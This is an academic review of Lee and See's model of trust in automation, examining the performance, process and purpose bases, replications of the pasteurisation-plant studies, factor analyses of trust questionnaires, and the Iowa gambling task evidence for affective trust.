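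A more serious ambiguity is that purpose has two meanings. Lee and See define it by whether people use the automation as its designers intended, but they also use it to cover whether the designers meant well by the user. They write that purpose reflects a perceived "positive orientation toward the trustor", and they put loyalty, concern and the motivation to lie under the same heading.

Suppose the maker of a navigation app takes money from shops to send drivers past them. A driver who follows its directions is using the app as intended, but the intention is not to her benefit. Her problem is the maker's lack of goodwill. A hiker who uses an honest road navigation app on a mountain path has a problem of fit, because the designers wish her no harm but did not build the app for her situation. Knowing what the app is for would help the hiker, but the driver may already know that and still need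 to know who pays for it.

The two meanings of purpose seldom conflict in a pasteurisation plant, where the owner, the designer and the operator all want safe milk. Cruise control is nearly as simple, since neither the manufacturer nor the driver wants a crash. Mayer and colleagues recognised part of the problem when they noted that "intentions" and "motives" are broader terms than benevolence, because they can include a wish for profit. Lee and See's purpose covers all three terms, so saying that people trust a product "on the basis of purpose" doesn't specify whether they think it is right for the job or meant to serve their interests.

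### How the terms have drifted

In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) describe a workflow in which an AI agent drafts a company's software design documents and people review every draft. Thirteen architects and engineers spent about half an hour generating and correcting such a document and were then interviewed, partly about trust. Klatt and colleagues match the participants' conditions for trust to Lee and See's three bases.

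One participant wanted to see the agent produce at least four or five accurate designs before trusting it. Klatt and colleagues call trust earned this way "process trust". But under Lee and See's 2004 definitions, a record of accurate output counts as performance, which includes historical operation.

Participants also trusted the agent less when it had to make inferences beyond the documentation it had. One participant put trust at about 90 for the most general diagrams and 60 or 70 for the most detailed. Klatt and colleagues treat this as a matter of performance, which is reasonable if the concern is that the diagrams will be wrong. But whether a method suits situations where information is missing is a question of process in Lee and See's sense. Klatt and colleagues also call this condition "abstraction level", but it refers to how detailed the diagrams are and is unrelated to attributional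 abstraction.

The last of these conditions was whether the documented design was good. Klatt and colleagues assign this to purpose and call it "an integrity belief", even though Lee and See pair integrity with process. The assignment to purpose is easier to defend than the integrity label. The agent's job was to document designs, not to judge them, so anyone who takes a tidy document as proof of a sound design is using the agent for something it was not built to do.

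Klatt and colleagues describe their matching as interpretive, not as a "validated coding". Their use of "process" is understandable, because in everyday English the word suggests something that happens over time, as earning trust does, and Mayer and colleagues count consistent past actions as evidence of integrity. But the label can affect what a company does next. A manager who hears that the engineers lack process trust, and who knows the term from Lee and See, would probably try to explain to them how the agent works, but the engineer who asked for four or five accurate designs wanted to see more of its output.

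## How the three bases support one another, and which comes first

In Lee and See's model, trust depends on what people infer about one basis from another as well as on what they observe. For example, an engineer may want to see four or five accurate designs before she trusts an AI agent. To judge from those whether the next design will be accurate, she has to assume something about how the agent works.

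### From behaviour to intent and back

The inferences can run in either direction. A driver whose adaptive cruise control has slowed smoothly behind several hundred cars can conclude that it has a sound way of measuring the gap, an inference from performance to process. If she reads that the controller ignores stationary objects, she can infer purpose from process and conclude that its designers built it for flowing traffic and not to prevent every collision. Starting from purpose, a driver who knows only that the system is for motorways can guess that its sensors suit vehicles travelling in the same direction, and so predict that it will do badly in a street full of parked vans. Reasoning from purpose is especially useful because she can form expectations about situations in which she has never seen the car perform.

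Muir and Moray found possible signs of such reasoning in the simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators who came to distrust one function of an automatic component also trusted another of its functions less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component. They may have taken the fault as evidence about a mechanism that both functions shared. A simpler explanation is that people form one opinion of each component and apply it to everything the component does.

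Lee and See expect trust to suffer when the inferences show poor correspondence or poor coherence. Correspondence is poor when an inference conflicts with an observation. For example, a driver might infer from six months of smooth braking that the car detects whatever is in front of it, then find that it keeps going towards a stopped lorry. Coherence is poor when the levels conflict with one another. An advertisement might present the cruise control as a way to relax in town traffic, while the manual explains that the radar cannot detect pedestrians. A buyer can notice this conflict between purpose and process before seeing how the car performs.

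Lee and See's example of poor coherence is a manager whose actions do not match the intentions he conveys, a mismatch that Gabarro found in 1978 to be particularly damaging to trust. But an employee who predicts the manager's actions from his stated intentions, and then sees him act differently, has also found poor correspondence. Poor coherence and poor correspondence are hard to separate whenever one of the conflicting bases is performance, because performance is what people observe. They can be clearly distinguished only when process conflicts with purpose.

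A person's beliefs about the automation can also be consistent with one another and still be wrong. The officers of the Royal Majesty held such beliefs for most of the voyage that ended near Nantucket, because the GPS's good record and the alarm's silence seemed to confirm each other. Lee and See argue that, because inferences support trust, a design that makes them easier to draw would promote a more appropriate level of trust. This follows only if the easier inferences are also correct.

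### Robust and fragile trust

Lee and See write that trust can be quite robust when it rests on several bases and quite fragile when it rests on one. For example, two drivers' cars might both fail to brake for a stopped lorry. One driver knew only that the system had a good record, so she cannot tell how many more failures there will be. The other already knew that the controller ignores stationary objects. The failure frightens him, but it fits what he knew, so he keeps using the system in flowing traffic and watches for queues.

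Lee and See also claim that it matters which basis a person has for trust, as well as how many. They argue that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. They use both ideas to explain why trust in automation had looked robust in some cases and fragile in others, but the evidence they cite comes from research on trust between people.

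Lee and See cite a 1985 survey of established couples by Rempel and colleagues for the claim about motives. Rempel now calls that study "seriously under-powered", meaning it had too few participants to give reliable results, and regards its findings as preliminary. A later two-year study gives the idea better support. Miller and Rempel (2004) found that trust grew or shrank depending on whether people credited their partner with good motives even when they thought the partner had behaved badly.

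This may not carry over to machines. A caring partner who lets someone down will probably try to do better next time, so it makes sense to consider their motive. A carmaker's good intentions do not help its radar detect a lorry. They might lead the company to issue a software update, but until then the driver has no reason to expect a different result.

Direct tests with automation are scarce. Jieun Lee (not the John D. Lee of the 2004 model) describes an experiment that comes fairly close to one in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Fifty-six drivers used a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed. All of them learned beforehand that they might have to take over, and half also learned what the warning would look like and what could cause it, such as heavy fog or a broken sensor. On the third of four drives, the system gave a five-second warning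 on a bend and switched itself off, because of fog for some drivers and a malfunction for others.

Drivers rated their trust out of 100. On average, it fell by about 2 points among those with the extra information and about 5 points among the rest. The smaller drop fits the idea of robust trust, but drivers varied so much that the difference could easily be chance, and Lee found no significant effect of the information on trust. In both groups, trust recovered after a fault-free fourth drive.

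Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. The extra information explained part of the process, but it also led drivers to expect the failure, and people may react less to events they expect. The same problem affects a 2013 study by Beggiato and Krems. As Lee reports it, drivers who had read about critical situations started with less trust but did not lose much of it when the automation failed. Lee also cites a finding from Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, that a malfunction reduced trust more among drivers who knew little about the system than a known limitation did among drivers who knew a lot. Those groups differed in both their knowledge and the kind of failure they experienced. None of these results isolates the effect of the number of bases supporting a driver's trust.

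### Which basis comes first

Rempel and colleagues expected trust between partners to rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Zuboff described a similar sequence in which workers adapting to new technology moved from trial and error to understanding and then to faith. Bonnie Muir predicted the same order as Rempel for trust in machines.

The survey of couples could not establish this order, because it studied existing relationships rather than following them from the start. Forty years later, Rempel writes that there is still little research on how trust develops.

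Muir and Moray tested the prediction in the pasteurisation plant. Operators rated the automatic pump for predictability, dependability and faith, and rated their overall trust in it. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust early on, but as the operators gained experience, dependability and later predictability became the best predictor. This order was the reverse of what Muir had expected. According to Jieun Lee, the study had only six participants, all engineering students.

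The finding that faith came first applies only to the three ratings in this comparison, so it does not show that the operators ignored performance at the start. Muir and Moray also asked about competence, which Lee and See count as performance, and found that overall trust depended mainly on it.

Lee and See answered that the bases are levels of abstraction, not stages of development. People can start at any level, depending on what they know. Muir and Moray's operators had read what the automation was for but had seen little of its performance, so their early trust rested on purpose. Lee and See compared them to members of temporary work groups, who also have to trust one another before they have much shared history.

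On this view, the order depends on the display, the documentation and the training. That order may also affect later trust. According to *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust*, an article about such groups, first impressions are fragile and often very inaccurate, yet they influence later trust more than researchers had believed. If the same is true of automation, an operator who starts with a statement of purpose may interpret a later fault differently from one who starts with a record of performance, even after both have the same information.

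### The replication

Lee, Yamani and their co-authors rebuilt the pasteurisation task to test whether Muir and Moray's result would hold. In their plan, *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, they predicted that it would, and that faith would be the main basis of trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability.

In the experiment described in Jieun Lee's thesis, twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan began with a detailed manual and then practised for about ten sessions on average. They had to pasteurise as much milk as possible, running a heater by hand and a pump either by hand or automatically. After training, each student ran nine versions of the plant. In some, the pump's response was off by a constant 10% or by a random amount, and in some the display was inaccurate in similar ways. Three students let the main tank run empty, which shut down the plant,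 so Lee analysed the data from the other nine.

The table shows how well each rating predicted overall trust in the pump. Each figure is an R², the share of the variation in operators' overall trust that the rating accounts for. A value of 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| When the operators gave their ratings | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
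| First training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Plant with no faults | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dependability was the best predictor every time, so Lee and colleagues concluded in 2021 that they had not reproduced Muir and Moray's order. But its lead is less secure than it appears in the table. In two of the four rows, ratings of dependability and predictability were so similar that the analysis could not separate their effects properly. In the first training session, predictability and faith together predicted trust about as well as dependability did alone.

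The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. The question about dependability was how far the operator could "count on the pump to do its job". This is nearly the same as the question about overall trust, which was how far the operator trusted the pump. The two answers would probably agree whatever the operators' trust was based on. The question about faith was whether the pump would cope with other conditions in the future. It is a weak measure of what Lee and See call purpose because it did not mention the designers' intentions. These questions came from Muir and Moray's questionnaire, so their result has the same weakness.

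Jieun Lee suggests that people trust machines differently now because automation is much more familiar than it was in the 1980s. The students in the replication used the automatic pump 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original study. But the studies took place in different countries and used some different plant settings, and only the original offered participants a bonus. One study had nine participants and the other had six, so chance could also explain much of the difference.

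Another experiment in the thesis used engineering students, as Muir and Moray had. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at three of the four points, but faith was the best predictor in the last training session, with an R² of 0.72 against 0.24 for dependability. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) reported two experiments in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, which overlaps with this part of the thesis. Dependability was again the best predictor at first, and predictability and faith became important later. The evidence against faith coming first is therefore more consistent than the evidence for any particular order after that.

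### Could Lee and See's answer be wrong?

The claim that the order depends on information fits almost any result if one infers afterwards what people knew. When faith comes first, one can infer that they had learned the purpose, and when dependability comes first, that they had learned about the process, perhaps from the detailed manual that the students in Japan read before they started.

The claim is easier to refute when we know what people have learned in the meantime. By the end of training, the students had seen a great deal of the pump's performance, so predictability should have become a better predictor of their trust. Instead, its R² fell from 0.83 in the first training session to 0.42 in the last. This is only weak evidence against Lee and See, given nine participants and those questions.

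Lee and See could reply that the students inferred the pump's dependability from its performance. Their model allows this inference, which is plausible. Allowing such inferences makes the model realistic, but it also makes its account of the order of the three bases hard to test. If information about performance can lead to trust in the process, a rating of dependability can't be used to tell which kind of information produced it.

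In Jieun Lee's driving study, drivers first gave ratings after reading the instructions but before driving. Dependability was slightly ahead of faith in both groups, with an R² of 0.76 against 0.67 among drivers with the extra information and 0.72 against 0.66 among the rest, although faith might have been expected to lead because the drivers had no record of performance to go on. After a practice drive, faith led in the less informed group. However, the thesis prints the same question for dependability and faith. Unless that is a misprint, the gap between them means very little.

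A better experiment would tell one group the automation's purpose, explain to another how it works and show a third its past performance. It would measure trust with questions that clearly distinguish the three bases. If Lee and See's answer is right, each group's early trust will depend mainly on the kind of information it received. The answer is wrong if early trust depends mainly on the same basis in all three groups.

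## Whether questionnaires find three separate bases

Operators in Lee and Moray's pasteurisation study rated each basis of trust separately, but separate ratings don't show that people hold three separate opinions. An operator who has decided that the pump is useless may give it a low rating on all three.

### What factor analysis can test

Researchers test whether people judge performance, process and purpose separately by asking several questions about each basis and checking which answers correlate. For example, a questionnaire might have two questions on each. If people have only a general opinion of the machine, all six answers will correlate about equally, say at 0.7. If they judge the three bases separately, answers about the same basis might still correlate at 0.7, but answers about different bases might correlate at only 0.3.

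Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods for finding such clusters. It treats each cluster as the result of a factor, an opinion that nobody can observe directly. Each question has a loading, which is near 1 if the answers to it follow the factor closely and near 0 if they have little to do with it.

In an exploratory analysis, software groups the questions using only the correlations. In a confirmatory analysis, the researchers decide beforehand which questions belong to which factor, and the software compares the correlations this arrangement would produce with the real ones. A close match shows that the arrangement is compatible with the data, but another might match just as well, so it helps to compare several. In both kinds of analysis, the researchers name the factors after reading the questions.

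Lee and See's model allows people to infer one basis of trust from another, so strong correlations between scores for the three bases would not refute it. Such correlations would, however, make separate scores less useful to a designer who wants to know what to fix.

### A three-part scale made from older questions

The best-known questionnaire with a part for each basis was originally developed to measure trust in computers. In 2000, Madsen and Gregor asked experienced computer users what they associated with such trust, compared the answers with existing theories, and produced a 25-item questionnaire with five parts: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment. People answer on a 12-point scale from "Not at All" to "Very Much".

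Chancey and colleagues adapted three of the five parts, 15 items in total, for a 2017 experiment on how people respond to alarms. They relabelled reliability as performance, understandability as process and faith as purpose. A typical reliability item is "The system performs reliably". The understandability items concern whether users can form a mental picture of the system and predict what it will do, and the faith items concern whether it will cope in situations they have not tried.

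The new labels fit only roughly. Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, object that reliability is only part of what Lee and See mean by performance, which would also include technical competence, something Chancey and colleagues left out. Understandability is a doubtful measure of trust in a process, since understanding a machine can also lower trust in it. The faith items, like Muir and Moray's, leave out the designers' intentions.

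Chancey and colleagues reported high internal consistency, meaning that people gave similar answers to questions on the same subject. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure, has a maximum of 1 and was 0.96 for performance, 0.91 for process, 0.93 for purpose and 0.97 for all the questions together. But in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a review of questionnaires about trust in machines, Razin and Feigh (2023) advise keeping alpha below 0.95 or even 0.9, because a higher figure suggests that the questions repeat one another.

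We can also use the four alphas to estimate roughly how separate the three parts were. If each part has five questions and the answers all vary by about the same amount, two answers from the same part correlate at about 0.74 on average, and two answers from different parts at about 0.66. So people who found the system reliable also tended to say they understood it and had faith in it.

### The 2024 factor analysis

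Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, tested this scale alongside an older one by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. Jian and colleagues collected words that people associated with trust and distrust, had others rate how similar the words were, and wrote 12 items from the resulting clusters, rather than starting from a theory of trust. Some items express trust ("The system is reliable") and others distrust ("I am wary of the system"). The Jian scale was the most used of the dozen leading questionnaires that Razin and Feigh examined, appearing in 21.7% of the experimental works in their sample.

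The data came from 129 undergraduates at Old Dominion University in Virginia, each of whom had taken part in one of four experiments with a simple flight simulator. They did a continuous tracking task with a joystick while monitoring the state of the aircraft, and an imperfect automated aid alerted them to problems. Some experiments added a third task, such as managing fuel or tuning a radio.

The students rated the aid more than once, so Yamani and colleagues used a multilevel analysis. This separates differences between people (one student generally trusts the aid more than another) from changes within a person (a student trusts it less after one trial than after the next). They applied the same model at both levels. In this model, the Chancey scale had factors for performance, process and purpose under a general trust factor, and the Jian scale had factors for trust and distrust under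 its own general factor. They measured how closely the two general factors were related.

Performance, process and purpose formed three distinct factors, and trust and distrust formed two on the Jian scale. But the two general factors were only weakly related. Jian's trust factor predicted all three of Chancey's factors with small to medium effects, while the distrust factor predicted none of them. Yamani and colleagues conclude that the scales probably measure different things, and that researchers should not use the Jian scale to test arguments based on Lee and See's theory.

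This is the most direct statistical support for the three bases, but all four experiments took place in the same laboratory with the same simple kind of alerting aid. Two of the researchers had helped to create the Chancey scale. The team checked whether the expected factors fitted the data, but not whether one or two factors would fit almost as well.

The aid also gave the students little basis for judging its performance, process and purpose separately. Yamani and colleagues acknowledge that its failures were random, whereas a real system's failures have causes that an operator might discover. Students could therefore learn how often the aid was wrong but not why. They also had little reason to doubt its purpose. Razin and Feigh point out that people in a laboratory often do not consider whether a robot might have goals that compete with theirs.

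With so little information, the students may have separated the three sets of questions partly by their wording. Razin and Feigh warn that similarly worded questions tend to cluster, which can create factors that don't correspond to any real difference in opinion. Questions about understanding a system are worded like one another and quite differently from questions about believing in it when in doubt, so people could answer the two sets differently without having two kinds of trust.

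A similar doubt applies to the weak link between the scales. Several of Jian's items, such as those on reliability, dependability and integrity, seem to match Lee and See's bases well, so one would expect the scales to agree better than they did. Yamani and colleagues attribute the weak link largely to the distrust items. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) has also reanalysed data from the Jian scale with two factors. But the distrust items are the negatively worded ones, and Razin and Feigh advise caution about any factor made up only of such items, since people may answer negative statements differently whatever their subject.

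### Ratings that move separately

If the bases are distinct, it should be possible to change the rating for one without changing the rating for another. In an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), students did a joystick tracking task at different levels of difficulty while an aid that was 70% reliable helped them monitor four engine gauges. When tracking was harder, they rated the aid lower on performance and process but not lower on purpose. This was one of the four experiments that Yamani and colleagues later reanalysed.

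The aid was no less reliable when the students were busy, so the lower performance rating did not reflect a change in its performance. Perhaps students with less attention to spare found it harder to follow what the aid was doing. They had learned nothing new about why it was built, so on Lee and See's account they had no reason to change their ratings for purpose.

Yamani and colleagues take this result as a sign that the bases are somewhat independent, but the evidence is modest. The faith questions may be less sensitive than the others, and a clear effect on one rating but not on another does not establish that the two effects differ. The performance and process ratings also fell together, so the experiment gives no reason to separate those two bases.

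The remaining experiments make it hard to know what influences the ratings, because different scales gave different results. In one, telling students to put the tracking task first removed the effect of workload on the performance rating, but the Jian scale did not show this. In another, students who had three tasks rather than two reported more trust on the Jian scale but about the same trust on the Chancey scale.

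### What other questionnaires contain

Razin and Feigh collected 173 experimental works and found 62 different questionnaires in them. In a third of the experiments, the researchers wrote their own questionnaire. About a quarter of the questionnaires had no evidence of reliability or validity, and another quarter had only Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency.

Razin and Feigh then compared the 25 questionnaires that measured several factors and had adequate supporting evidence, and sorted their contents into ten factors. Four of these correspond to parts of Lee and See's model. Process has two rows in the table because Lee and See include both understanding and integrity under it, while Razin and Feigh treat them as separate factors.

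| Basis in the 2004 model | Closest factor in Razin and Feigh | Questionnaires with this factor, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Capability-based trust | 19 |
| Process, as understanding | Shared mental model | 12 |
| Process, as integrity | Structural trust | 9 |
| Purpose | Affective trust | 15 |

Capability-based trust is the belief that the system can do the task and will do it reliably. Structural trust is the belief that it will follow expected norms and laws, and affective trust is the belief that it will support the user's goals. Razin and Feigh treat the shared mental model as something that precedes and supports trust, rather than as a form of trust, although they admit that the distinction is not sharp.

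Performance and purpose therefore have fairly good counterparts in this review, but process does not. Razin and Feigh find that understanding a machine differs from expecting it to follow the rules, and they count only the expectation as a form of trust. Lee and See could accept much of this, since they call process information a basis for trust. It is harder to defend a questionnaire that reports a "process trust" score from questions about understanding.

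Razin and Feigh also pooled the statistical relationships between the factors. Capability-based trust had a partial correlation of 0.47 with people's general trust in the machine, compared with 0.40 for structural trust and 0.37 for affective trust. A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related after allowing for others. On these figures, capability clearly matters, but not much more than the other two. The pooled results are shaky because 15 of the 29 relationships came from a single study, and where several studies were available the results usually varied a great deal.

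Alsaid and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring trust*, compared the wording of 626 items from 46 questionnaires, including some about trust in people and online shops. Their software represented each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings had similar numbers, and then placed the items on a map. They found that Lee and Moray's three bases were "apparent in some of the words", giving "reliable" as an example of performance, "dependable" of process and "role" of purpose. But "reliable" and "dependable" were next to each other on the map, and elsewhere in the paper Alsaid and colleagues assign both words to performance.

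They also measured how widely each questionnaire's items were spread over the map, and took a wide spread as a sign that a questionnaire covers more dimensions of trust. The Chancey scale, though designed to cover three bases, had a spread of 3.3, the narrowest of any automation questionnaire with more than one item. The Jian scale had a spread of 53.0. Yet the Madsen and Gregor questionnaire, from which Chancey and colleagues took their items with only light changes, had a spread of 45.7. Such changes could hardly have narrowed the meaning by a factor of 14, so the measure probably depends too much on small differences in wording to show how many dimensions a questionnaire covers. It also describes the vocabulary of questionnaire writers, which may differ from the way users think.

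### Before and after people use a product

Cui and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire directly from Lee and See's model, with seven items for each basis. They gave it to 326 people in China who had never used a highly automated driving system, and found two factors instead of three. Performance and process merged into one factor, along with two items about the designers' intended use. The items about faith and benevolence formed the other. A second survey, about a less automated driving system, found the same two factors.

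Cui and colleagues conclude that purpose has two parts, a factual understanding of what the system is for and a feeling that it is well disposed towards the user. Lee and See's definition is ambiguous between these two meanings, and people's answers in this study separated into the same two parts.

When the participants rated the navigation system on their phones, which nearly all of them had used, three factors appeared. Cui and colleagues say that this version reflects Lee and See's model. The number of factors matches the model, but items from different bases are mixed together. The item about understanding how the system works was grouped with the items on faith and benevolence. The factor they call process had only three items, one of which was a purpose item about using the system within its limits. In a later check with robot vacuum cleaners and face-recognition payment, this factor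 had an alpha of 0.62, below the 0.7 standard that Cui and colleagues had set.

The evidence for the extra factors was weak. Cui and colleagues kept any factor with a value above 1, meaning it accounted for more variation than an average single question. In the first survey, the first factor scored 9.81 and the second only 1.03. For phone navigation, the third factor scored 1.06. The results also don't establish that using a product splits one opinion into two, because the "before" and "after" ratings concerned different products. People may judge a phone app and a self-driving car differently regardless of how much they have used either.

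### Tests with AI systems

Recent surveys about AI have not found a stable set of three either. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) includes a check of an 11-item scale based on the three qualities from Mayer and colleagues. These are competence, integrity and benevolence, which correspond to performance, process and purpose. A model with three factors fitted almost the same as one that merged integrity with benevolence (0.957 and 0.955 on one common index). But in the three-factor model, integrity and benevolence correlated at 0.966, which made them practically indistinguishable, so the researchers dropped that model. If they had tested only the three-factor model and looked only at that index, they could have reported that it fitted.

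*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports three factors that differ from Lee and See's: instrumental trust, relational trust and trust grounded in transparency. In a sample of 455 people, the questions about benevolence grouped with those about competence, and the questions about integrity mostly did too. The researchers removed all four benevolence and integrity questions. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found four factors from 22 items, including competence and an affective factor. The affective factor had items such as "AI is my close friend", which would not suit a study of industrial equipment such as a pasteuriser.

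Different bases merged in different surveys. In one, integrity merged with benevolence, and in another, both merged with competence. In Cui and colleagues' first two surveys, performance merged with process. Some of this variation must come from the choice of questions, since a factor can appear only if the survey includes items for it.

Wischnewski and Beisemann used a method that allows for a general opinion and specific ones at the same time. Participants read about three fictional machine-learning systems, which detected skin cancer, identified poisonous mushrooms or drove a car. The analysis found one global trust factor and five specific ones. The global factor accounted for roughly 75% to 80% of the variation in people's total scores. That is about what one would expect if trust is a single attitude based on several kinds of information, but Lee and See's model has only three bases.

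## Analytic, analogical and affective ways of forming trust

Lee and See describe three processes by which people can turn the same information about automation into trust. The analytic process is reasoning about what the information implies, the analogical process is matching the automation or the situation to a category or rule, and the affective process is responding emotionally, especially when something confirms or violates expectations.

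### A false alarm at three in the morning

Suppose a smoke detector outside a hotel bathroom wakes the night porter, who goes upstairs and finds no fire. The detector has now gone off 20 times, and only one of those alarms was real.

A porter who reasons analytically calculates how tonight's false alarm changes the proportion of alarms that have been real. It falls only slightly, from one in 19 (5.3%) to one in 20 (5%). If going upstairs costs £5 of his time and ignoring a real fire would cost £100,000 on average, ignoring an alarm has an expected cost of £5,000, so he should keep checking.

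A porter who thinks analogically looks for a category. He may know that steam sets off detectors near bathrooms, and assume steam caused this alarm without doing any arithmetic. He may have heard from the day porter that this detector is "always going off". Or he may follow a rule in the hotel's manual to check every alarm from a certified detector. He could trust the same detector, with the same record, a lot or very little, depending on which category or rule comes to mind.

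The affective response might be annoyance at losing sleep and embarrassment at waking the guests. When the detector next goes off, he feels annoyed again before he has thought about anything, and he climbs the stairs more slowly. A colleague who was on duty during the one real fire may feel a jolt of fear at the same sound and run.

### Calculation, roles and hearsay

The analytic process comes from a tradition in organisational research that treats trust as a rational choice. On this view, people use experience to estimate how likely the other party is to act well, consider that party's interests, and choose the option with the best expected result. Oliver Williamson argued in 1993 that trust in business is mainly a calculation of this kind.

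Lee and See think analytic accounts are useful for working out how much people ought to trust, but doubt that they describe how trust develops. Earlier studies had found that expert decision-makers seldom calculate consciously or compare every option. In the smoke detector example, the hotel's insurer is more likely to do the calculation than a night porter.

Forming trust by analogy, from categories and roles, takes less effort than forming it analytically. For example, people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation the profession requires. This trust can disappear if whatever guarantees it is removed. In a 2002 study by Malhotra and Murnighan, people's trust fell substantially after they lost the binding contracts that had defined their roles.

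For automation, the main evidence is a 1995 experiment on alarms by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller. People tend to respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms. The experimenters counteracted this effect with gossip suggesting that the false alarm rate was lower than it really was.

The experiment is good evidence that hearsay can change how people respond to an alarm, but it is less clear that hearsay works by analogy. A rumour about the false alarm rate is testimony about performance, so a porter who hears that half the alarms are real can use that figure directly in his calculation. He will then be reasoning correctly from false information. Lee and See's analogical process covers rules, roles, reputations and gossip, and only some of these involve matching one thing to another.

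### The influence of feeling on reasoning

The three processes work together. Lee and See's diagram shows reasoning and analogy both influencing feeling, and uses bolder lines to show that feeling influences them more strongly. The resulting trust also affects which information people notice and how they interpret it. An annoyed porter might remember the false alarms vividly, forget the real one, and then reason soundly from a distorted record. His reasoning has less effect on his annoyance, which may persist after he has worked out that he should keep checking. Lee and See conclude that trust is ultimately "an affective response", though reasoning and analogy influence it.

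Lee and See cite a 2001 article by Loewenstein, Weber, Hsee and Welch to support the difference in strength, but no measurements from people using automation. The difference would be hard to measure. An experimenter could make people angry with a detector and see how far their estimate of its accuracy fell, then correct the estimate and see how far their anger subsided. But each result would depend on how much the experimenter had changed the anger or the estimate.

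Lee and See also compare their processes with a classification of behaviour that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. In knowledge-based behaviour, which corresponds to the analytic process, operators form and evaluate plans using a mental model of how the system functions. In rule-based behaviour, which corresponds to the analogical process, a familiar condition prompts a familiar action. The porter follows a rule if he opens a window whenever an alarm sounds near a bathroom. If the alarm keeps sounding after the steam has cleared, he needs a mental model. Rasmussen also described skill-based behaviour, which is practised action that needs little conscious attention. Lee and See don't pair this with the affective process.

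Lee and See write that emotions can guide people when no rule applies and they lack the capacity to calculate. This is plausible for a busy operator, but it does not explain why feeling should dominate when people have time to think. Lee and See turn to neurology for evidence on that point.

### The gambling task and its critics

In the Iowa gambling task, players choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card in two of the decks wins $100 of play money, and every card in the other two wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. After these losses, the $100 decks lose $25 per card on average, while the $50 decks gain $25. Players have to learn this by playing.

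The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa gave the task to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. These patients could still reason and remember, but they kept choosing from the $100 decks, which healthy players learned to avoid. In a 1997 study, the researchers measured how well players' skin conducted electricity and found that healthy players, unlike the patients, sweated slightly more before choosing from a bad deck. The Iowa group reported that healthy players showed this response, and began to choose well, before they knew which decks were bad.

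According to Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, such bodily reactions mark options as good or bad based on past outcomes, and so influence later choices. Lee and See took the results as strong support for the importance of emotion in decisions, and suggested that emotional reactions may also be a critical element of trust in automation.

A few months after Lee and See's review appeared, Maia and McClelland (2004) argued in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* that players know much more than the Iowa group had thought. The Iowa group had used open-ended questions, such as asking players to tell them everything they knew about the game. Maia and McClelland put those questions to 20 students and got much the same results. They gave another 20 students a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every ten, asking them to rate each deck, estimate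 its wins and losses, and name the deck they would pick if they could use only one.

At every stage, most of the students could identify one of the decks that had served them best so far, and they identified such a deck more reliably than they chose one. Nearly all those who chose well could also give estimates that justified their choice. Maia and McClelland accept that unconscious feelings may play a part, but see no need to assume that they do. They add that the 1997 evidence of players choosing well without such knowledge was not statistically significant.

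The sweating and the patients' choices also have other explanations. In a modified game by Tomb and colleagues, the good decks had the more variable outcomes, and players' skin responses were stronger before they chose from those decks. The response may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than danger. The patients may just have had trouble changing their behaviour. The $100 decks look best at the start, and one of them pays out nine times before costing the player $1,250. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with the same damage did about as well as healthy players.

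Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. The lack of patients matters because some patients could say which decks were bad and still chose from them. Emotion may normally help people act on what they know, in which case it could still be necessary even though healthy players know which decks are bad.

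Reviews since then have found only small effects. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) reviewed 20 studies of 1,364 healthy people in *Sweating the small stuff*. Across 15 of the studies, stronger skin responses before choosing correlated with better performance (0.22), accounting for about 5% of the variation between players. Across eight studies, the difference in response between good and bad decks was smaller, at 0.10, and publication bias may have inflated it.

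Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, argue that averaging each player's responses hides the important effect, which occurs before each choice. They reanalysed 4,900 choices by 49 players. When a player's response was one standard deviation above their own average, the odds of choosing from a risky deck were 14% higher. This effect was confined to roughly the first 30 cards. The response might equally have been a warning that players had not yet learned to heed or excitement about a gamble.

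The game may also be a poor measure of good decisions. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) cites a literature review in which 13 of 17 studies found that people chose one of the bad decks as often as one of the good ones. Both decks cause losses on only one card in ten, so players may pay more attention to how often they lose than to how much.

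Lee and See's model would still hold without somatic markers. People could still form trust by reasoning, by analogy and by feeling, and purpose, process and performance would still describe what they know. Only the claim that feeling dominates even when people have time to think would be in doubt. The gambling studies were an odd basis for that claim, because a deck of cards does not act on anybody's behalf and so cannot be trusted under Lee and See's definition.

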